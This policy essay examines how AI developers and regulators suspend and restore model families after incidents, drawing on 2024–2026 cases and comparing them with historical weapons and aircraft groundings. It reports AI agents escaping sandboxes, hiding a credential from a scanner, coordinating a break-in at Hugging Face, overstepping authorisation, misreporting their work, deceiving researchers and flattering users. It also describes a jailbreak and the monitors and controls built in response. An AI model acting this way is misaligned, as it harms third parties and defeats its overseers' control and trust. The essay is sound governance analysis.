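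Google took much longer to restore one feature of its Gemini assistant. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from making images of people, after users had received pictures such as racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It promised extensive testing before bringing the feature back. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected this to take a few weeks, but the feature returned six months later, in August. It came back first for paying users, with a new image model and a ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. The rest of Gemini had kept working, which probably made the delay easier to bear.

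OpenAI could act faster in April 2025 because it had an earlier version to restore. An update had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger or bad ideas. OpenAI began the rollback three days after finishing the release. It later explained that the update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

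xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a fault of a different kind that July. Its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and xAI switched off its text replies there for a few days. It blamed instructions added to the software around the model, which had been active for about 16 hours, and said that the underlying model was not at fault. It released a new model, Grok 4, the next day. In January 2026 Grok users made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether, but restored access within about three weeks after X promised safeguards.

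In November 2025, Google removed Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, from its AI Studio website after a US senator complained that Gemma had generated a made-up sexual misconduct allegation against her. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

### A model paused, repaired and returned

In 2026 OpenAI also began to stop models that the public had never used. One had been designed to work for very long periods without help, and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test it was told to report results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding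 a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer environment it was working in, and posted the results on a public website. In another case it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checked whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately, and could pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

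Limited access resumed some weeks before OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The company had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since access resumed, but gave no dates for the pause. Replaying old failures is a sensible way to test a repair, much like recreating the Cruise collision in simulation. It provides weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen. OpenAI also noted that a replayed model does not always attempt the same misbehaviour again.

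### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was preparing that account, agents in another part of the company caused a much more serious incident. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes, without contact with one another or the internet. They got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data.

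Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and left more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had quickly worked out the answers to their tasks, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn about the scorer rather than to steal an answer key.

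OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced the behaviour partly to training. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Some of those attempts had earned rewards, which made similar behaviour more likely. The tests made the problem worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

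This is good evidence of a shared fault, because hundreds of separate runs went wrong in similar ways and OpenAI found the same tendency developing in training. But about 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, and some refused after recognising that it was wrong. The agents did not all run on the same model, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a tester who watched only a few copies could have concluded that the model was safe.

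OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. The responders took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the leaders handling the July response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

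The two-day stop had the same weakness as the first grounding of the Comet. In both cases, engineers fixed the faults they knew about and let operations resume before they understood the most important one. OpenAI had repaired the software that the agents exploited, but the agents still tended to look for another way out.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company has conceded that some should have led to an earlier response. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

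### Which models did OpenAI stop?

OpenAI's security staff received a new alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. They stopped the activity before pausing the models. By the end of 20 July they had blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most connections between research sandboxes and the internet. Over the same period, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company went well beyond the model that had led the attack and paused all use of its frontier models (its most capable ones) in research work that could run code or reach the internet through tools.

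OpenAI restricted the model family within days. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family was shut down and that its weights were locked away. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models built from it. On 29 July, somebody found one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the family still running, and OpenAI shut that down too.

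The late discovery shows how hard it can be to find every member of a family, even for a company that controls all the copies. The overlooked checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why nobody noticed it for six days. The Air Force could identify an unmodified Mark 39 by its serial number and list of alterations. Before an incident happens, a developer needs a similar record of which models came from which.

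In an update to its first public statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model "from research access". The model was a prototype that the company had never meant to release. Quarantining it protected against another break-in but also hindered the investigation, because the outside investigators could not run the model to test their explanations. Sandia's engineers, by contrast, could open the Goldsboro switches and see what had happened inside.

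The case for holding back two other models was less clear. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling to customers and which played a smaller part in the attack. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public collection. OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products, and there is no sign that it suspended Sol.

OpenAI kept Sol in service mainly because customers used it with safeguards that the tests had left out. In an experiment after the incident, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software made attempts to compromise outside systems more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. These results support keeping Sol in service, but they also mean that its safety depended heavily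 on the software around it. In a later test without those safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time. The Mark 39 similarly had an acceptable record as long as its arm/safe switch worked.

The other model was an internal one from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. On 19 July, agents running on this internal model used material left by the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. OpenAI described the model as distinct from Astra because it had different post-training, the later training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI could therefore accurately say that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

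Whether the distinction justified treating Astra separately depends on where the fault came from. Astra might not have had the fault if it arose in post-training, but different post-training might not have removed a fault that came from the base model or from methods used for both models. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and tested the model for the behaviour seen in July before releasing it, so the company did not rely on the distinction alone.

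### On what terms did the work resume?

OpenAI set no single date or condition for ending the restrictions. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each research workload, meaning each training job, test or other use of a model. A workload could resume once it met new requirements for isolation, network access, monitoring and review. The company gave safety research priority. Less dangerous cybersecurity tests did not automatically receive clearance when others did.

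OpenAI said the same approach applied to re-enabling any of the models it had shut down. Nothing published since August indicates that the main model or its derivatives have returned. The conditions for re-enabling them describe how staff might use a model safely, but not what would show that the model itself had been repaired.

OpenAI also paused training of models that had not taken part in the break-in. For two weeks, it stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, a stage in which models attempt tasks and receive rewards. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer. That run restarted on 28 August, once new security and safety requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A few smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

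The break-in was only part of the reason. On 7 August OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety framework, at which the company had committed to pausing development until it had better safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The pause was the first time it had halted any part of its development over safety. Since the two causes overlapped, we can't tell how long the pause would have lasted after the break-in alone.

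The new requirement that took the most resources was monitoring. Automatic detectors now had to monitor all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and every other use of Astra with tools. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also estimated that the same system would have sent an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

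That estimate is OpenAI's own, and it benefits from hindsight because the company had improved its detectors using what it learned from the incident. METR's investigation was mostly limited to events between 7 and 13 July, and left out OpenAI's plans for prevention and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, although METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed without a note in the text. The public therefore has independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but must rely on OpenAI's account of what it stopped and how safely it restarted.

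The lack of a fixed end date was not necessarily a weakness. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that a pause should give a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of lasting a set period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Mark 39 restriction worked this way, since each bomb returned to service once it had its new switch. But anyone could check whether a bomb had the switch, whereas OpenAI decided for itself whether each workload met its requirements. At the time of its August report, the company was still working out who had authority to approve a restart.

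### Astra and the model after it

OpenAI delayed Astra's release while it strengthened the model's safeguards, then released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By then it had confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Before the launch, OpenAI published results for some of the tests behind its decision, which makes this its best documented release hold.

One test surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with honeypots, tempting targets that exist only to record whether a model will attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these forbidden targets 56 percent of the time. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model tried to take, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

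These are large improvements, and the honeypot test addressed the behaviour that had caused the July incident. But OpenAI ran the test in a simulation, with tasks from the same set that had already exposed the problem. A model could do well on those tasks and still behave badly in an unfamiliar situation, so OpenAI supplemented its training by continuing to monitor Astra after release, with a system that could stop unauthorised actions.

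The improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within what the user had authorised and at accurately reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a more serious account from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during tests.

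OpenAI decided to shelve the successor to GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after describing Astra as its "most aligned model to date". One of the successor's failures was in staying within authorised limits, which had been one of Astra's clearest strengths. Good results for one model in a family are therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the developer has just worked hard on the behaviour in question.

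Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but did not think OpenAI's own judgement was enough. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. Baronchelli added that it was impossible to tell from the published information how likely this model was to cause harm.

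OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the hold only delayed an improvement. OpenAI reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

It is harder to show that the safety problem had gone. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document issued with the release, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which presumably concerns models that mislead users about obstacles they meet. That is close to one of the faults reported in September. The most useful comparison would test GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 in the same way on whether they stay within what they are authorised to do and report their work honestly. Outsiders cannot do this because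 they have never had access to GPT-6.1. OpenAI's public explanation in September also did not include a score that a later model would have to reach.

### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By early September it had also paused some training. Fortune (2026) noted that some people in the industry attributed its pause and OpenAI's to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary.

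On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company would not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse had improved. It had also delayed pretraining (the stage that produces the base model) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give it time to work on security and alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The measures did not affect models already on sale.

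The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that much of Anthropic's progress continued through smaller-scale research. The estimate comes from a model of future progress, is very uncertain, and measures only one possible benefit of the delay. The six-week delay could be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix a security weakness before training begins, even if powerful models arrive at almost the same time.

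### How close does any case come to the Mark 39?

OpenAI's July shutdown resembles the red-lining in several ways. After one incident, the company withdrew a whole model family, including derivatives and a checkpoint that had little or nothing to do with the incident. It moved the weights into restricted storage, much as the Air Force moved bombs into igloos. Other models could take over some of the work, as other bombs did for SAC. In both cases, people inside the organisation had seen signs of the danger earlier, but the restriction came only after an incident.

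But the bombs were in active service, so withdrawing them deprived commanders of weapons they relied on. OpenAI's model family consisted of research prototypes with no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did have customers, stayed in service although it had also taken part. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for this, because customers used Sol with extra safeguards. Even so, OpenAI's strictest measures in 2026 all applied to models that were easy to withdraw because they were either internal or not yet released. The Pentagon likewise found it easier to restrict the Safeguard missile before deployment than to take the W69 off alert.

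The Mark 39 also had a repair, Alt 197, available when it was red-lined. OpenAI had no equivalent for its research family and has not identified a change that would make those models fit for normal use. Its long-running model is a closer match, since the company paused it, changed both the model and its safeguards, and brought it back. But that case involved one model in limited use, and the repair came after the pause. In no known AI case has one incident led a developer to withdraw a model family from public service until each model received a specific repair.

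## Who can order a model family to be suspended?

In December 2026, the chief executive of the company that built a model family has the most direct power to suspend it. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European Union. California and New York have passed laws on reporting serious incidents, but officials there have no power to suspend a whole model family as the FAA can ground a whole aircraft type.

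### What the companies' own rules require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, written mainly to stop the company from building or releasing a model before it can control the model's risks. The frameworks therefore contain detailed rules about model capabilities but few about what to do when a model already in use misbehaves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its released models and some internal ones. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that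 Anthropic created to guard its public mission. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models would create much of the same danger anyway.

Anthropic has a written duty to delay in only two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable", meaning they could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That duty lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can already make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A dangerous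 fault in an ordinary Claude model already on sale would not trigger either duty.

Anthropic can still pause whenever it wants to, and in April 2026 it added wording to make this clear (Anthropic, 2026). The training delay it announced in November was voluntary, and the company itself judges when to end it. Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

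Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

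This is a serious argument about pausing the development of new models, but it applies less well to a faulty model already in service. Suspending that model removes a known danger, and whether people end up safer depends mostly on what customers use instead. If they switch to a model without the fault, whether an earlier version or a competitor's, the suspension has helped even if no other developer suspends a model.

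OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has a firmer rule for stopping. It sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, OpenAI could resume once it had written the standard down, but another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The halt rule was the reason for part of the Astra pause in August.

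An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, with a fast-track procedure for urgent cases. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The decision-maker also appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The framework applies to new or updated deployments, including significant changes in how people can use an existing model. But for a model already in service, OpenAI commits only to reviewing its safeguards if reasonable evidence suggests that they are failing. The framework also covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than that. OpenAI did have to protect against misbehaviour by any model with High cybersecurity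 ability that it used internally on a large scale, but no written rule required it to shut down the model's whole family if this protection failed, so its leaders had to make that decision themselves in July.

Under OpenAI's rules, if a model has not reached the High level, models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or compressing it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This saves a lot of repeated testing. But OpenAI has no corresponding rule for treating related models as suspect when one model develops a dangerous behavior.

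In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that nobody had been monitoring the model behind the break-in because the company had underestimated what it could do. When rules depend on capability, an estimate that is too low means the precautions never start, and an incident may be the first sign of the error. OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical level on 1 September, when it applied that level to Astra.

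The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels". Once a model reaches one, the company can put it on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. The company plans to update the safety case after release as testers find new problems. New evidence could therefore undermine a model's original approval, but Google would decide whether the approval still held.

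| Framework | What triggers a halt | What happens with released models | Who decides | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A "highly capable" model, in two competitive situations | Regular risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong safety argument, precautions as good as competitors', or loss of the lead |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical capability, or High capability without adequate safeguards | Review if safeguards seem to be failing | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Adequate safeguards |
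| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level without an accepted safety case | Updates to the safety case | Internal governance body | An accepted safety case |

Competition can also weaken the conditions for ending a halt on an AI model, whereas the Mark 39's condition for return did not depend on how safe anyone else's bombs were. Anthropic has an exception for losing its lead, and OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

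### What public authorities can do

The EU has the strongest public power written specifically for AI models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. The power is worded as a request, but a provider that ignores one can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

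Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning one of the most capable, offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Such a commitment could be a condition for letting a suspended model return, but the Article sets no standard test for lifting a restriction. It also refers to "the model", so officials who wanted to suspend a model family would have to work out which other models shared the fault.

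The Act also largely excludes research and testing on models before they reach the market. OpenAI's strictest measures in 2026 applied to such models, so the Commission might have had no power to order those measures. The boundary is uncertain because a model that a company uses internally to provide a product to customers may still count as on the market.

The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents are in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and following the Code is one way to show that they comply. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

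| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
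| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must regularly send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both states rely on disclosure and fines. A developer that reported a dangerous incident on time and followed its own framework could keep the model running without breaking the reporting rules.

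A duty to report still helps an authority that can stop a model, because officials cannot act on an incident they don't know about. But its usefulness depends on how the law defines an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to explain how it meets the California and EU rules, defines loss of control partly as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Breaking into another company's computers is not on that list, although copying its private data might count as theft. The framework's general threshold for severe harm is a contribution to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an event can be a clear warning about a model family and still fall far below both figures.

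The same document contains something close to a trigger for suspension. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records why, including foreseeable conditions "under which the justification may no longer hold". For models covered by the EU rules, a serious incident can require OpenAI to reassess the risk and update its report to the authorities. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI's rule bars deployment without further protection. The document does not specify whether OpenAI would withdraw a model from customers during the reassessment, whereas the FAA's MD-11 directive banned flight first.

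Authorities can sometimes use older laws to suspend a model. Italy's Garante interrupted ChatGPT in 2023 under data protection rules, and a court can order a company to stop conduct that breaks the law. But these powers were not designed for a fault shared by several models. A privacy regulator can act only on problems with personal data, and a lawsuit can take years.

### A plan for stopping models already in use

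The proposal closest to fleet grounding is in *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper borrows from how security teams respond to cyberattacks. It is concerned with models that a developer releases without realising how dangerous they are, and with models that become more dangerous after release, for example because users find new ways to apply them.

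They describe a range of responses, so that a developer does not have to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down:

- **Limits on users:** The developer blocks certain people or allows only those it has approved.
- **Limits on quantity:** It restricts how often or how much each customer can use the model.
- **Limits on capabilities:** It removes a tool or feature, or filters certain outputs.
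- **Limits on purpose:** It forbids high-risk uses.
- **Shutdown:** It takes the model off the market, temporarily or for good.

Most recent withdrawals and feature removals fit on this list. Google's removal of images of people from Gemini was a limit on capabilities, and OpenAI's quarantine of its research family in July was a shutdown. When models share a fault, the milder responses work only if the developer knows which users, tools or tasks trigger it.

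O'Brien and colleagues divide the work of handling an incident into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, carrying out the response, and recovery. Preparation matters most for the question of authority. Before an incident, the developer should identify likely threats, decide what evidence will trigger which response, and settle who can order it. It also needs the technical means to act, a fallback for customers who depend on the model, and contracts that allow it to interrupt service. Without those contracts, a company might hesitate to stop a model for fear that a hospital or bank could sue. They also want companies, regulators and standards bodies to agree on a common approach. Their proposal does not cover models with open weights.

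Developers have since adopted parts of this plan. OpenAI says it has an incident response plan with procedures for judging an incident's severity, containing it, finding the root cause and deciding whether to tell the authorities. In November it announced a system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system tracks research work across the company and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

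According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system identifies tasks that should stop and sends their identities to Control Room. The computers running the model then reject those tasks' next requests. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the computers reject every request until it recovers. The system covers all of OpenAI's research with frontier models, and the company says it already has ways to take down its public services. A central register of everything running should also make staff much less likely to overlook part of a withdrawn family, as they did in July, at least if someone has recorded which models belong to it.

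The three companies' frameworks also lack a public list of incidents that would lead to the suspension of a model family. In 2025, OpenAI lowered the priority of safety drills in favor of continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Those attempts can find weak safeguards, but they don't give managers practice deciding within hours whether to take a profitable product away from millions of people.

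### Should the developer be the one to decide?

In 1961 Sandia, a civilian laboratory, designed the Mark 39's new switch, and the Air Force, which held the bombs, installed it. A single AI developer, by contrast, builds a model, sells it, investigates its failures and decides when it is safe to use again.

The separation let Sandia's engineers recommend modifying every Mark 39 without being responsible for keeping bombers ready. But the laboratory had interests of its own, as some of its managers' resistance to the 1974 retrofit plan showed, and it could not order anyone to act on its warnings. The Pentagon could, and it was independent of the weapons' designers, but it relied on the weapons, which gave it a reason to discount dangers such as the W69's. An outside authority for AI would need to be independent of major users as well as developers, so a defence ministry that relied on a model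 would be a poor choice.

The strongest reason for outside authority is that a developer loses money and customers when it suspends a successful model, and the executives who decide are responsible for both. Internal safety staff can object, but executives can overrule them. Outsiders may not know how much influence those staff have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

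Competition makes the conflict worse. In its own policy, Anthropic argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have succeeded. A regulator could also apply the same suspension to every company whose models have a similar fault, for instance if several had trained on the same flawed data. No single developer can do that, or even find out whether its competitors have the problem.

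The main arguments for leaving suspension to developers are speed and knowledge. A developer can stop a model in seconds, and it has the logs, the weights and the people who trained it. A regulator would have to learn of the incident, understand it and issue an order. Even OpenAI's staff took weeks to recognise what their agents were doing, and outside officials who depended on the company for information would probably have been slower. Officials could also do harm by suspending too much, since businesses and public services may rely on a model with no ready substitute. And if every report could lead to a forced shutdown, employees might be reluctant to call a small failure an incident.

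These are good reasons to let developers act first, but weaker reasons to leave them in sole charge. Many of the fastest groundings in aviation were voluntary, though the FAA could have ordered them. That power probably encouraged airlines to act, because an airline that expects an order gains little by waiting. Fear of a shutdown could lead a company to hide an incident, but the penalties for concealment can be made much worse than the consequences of reporting, as they were for Cruise.

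Speed also matters less once a model has stopped, because a few more days of review usually cause only financial loss and inconvenience, whereas a few days' delay in suspending it can allow serious harm. It therefore makes sense to let a developer suspend a family immediately and without anyone else's approval, to let a public authority order a suspension if the developer will not, and to give someone other than the developer a say in the model's return.

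Anthropic's rules for external review offer a partial template for that last role. Reviewers must understand how safety tests can mislead, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company. The Trust approves the reviewers and can request a review itself. The reviewers see almost everything in the risk report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But a full review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. It also normally begins after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Reviewers can publicly disagree with that decision, but they cannot keep a model out of service.

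## When is one incident enough to suspend a model family, and which models should be covered?

Whoever suspends a model family has to specify which models the order covers. In 1961, the Air Force could separate suspect Mark 39s from the rest by checking whether each bomb had the new switch. AI models have no such part, so the group has to be defined by something the models share, which could be their weights, base model, training data or method, or the tools and safeguards around them.

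The US government drew a boundary of this kind in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

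Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

This was closer to the Mark 39 restriction than any voluntary suspension by an AI developer, because it took two released models away from their users and one came back with a new safeguard. It also showed that federal officials can stop released models within hours by using a power written for other purposes. But it is hard to tell whether they suspended the right models. The weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, so a suspension covering only models with those safeguards would have left Mythos 5 available. Including Mythos 5 made sense only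 if officials were worried about the underlying model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

### Four possible boundaries

| Boundary | Fault it would catch | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | One that arose in training a single model | The same fault in earlier versions and derivatives |
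| Shared base model | One that arose in pretraining and survived later training | One from later training that models with other bases also received |
| Shared training data or method | A bad reward, poisoned data or a faulty teacher model | One in the software around the model |
| Shared tools or safeguards | A weak filter, bad instructions or a leaky sandbox | One in the weights, which would go wherever the model goes |

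A suspension should cover at least every product that uses the same weights as the model in the incident, whatever the product is called. In July, this rule would have covered OpenAI's main research model but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which reproduced one of the same exploits.

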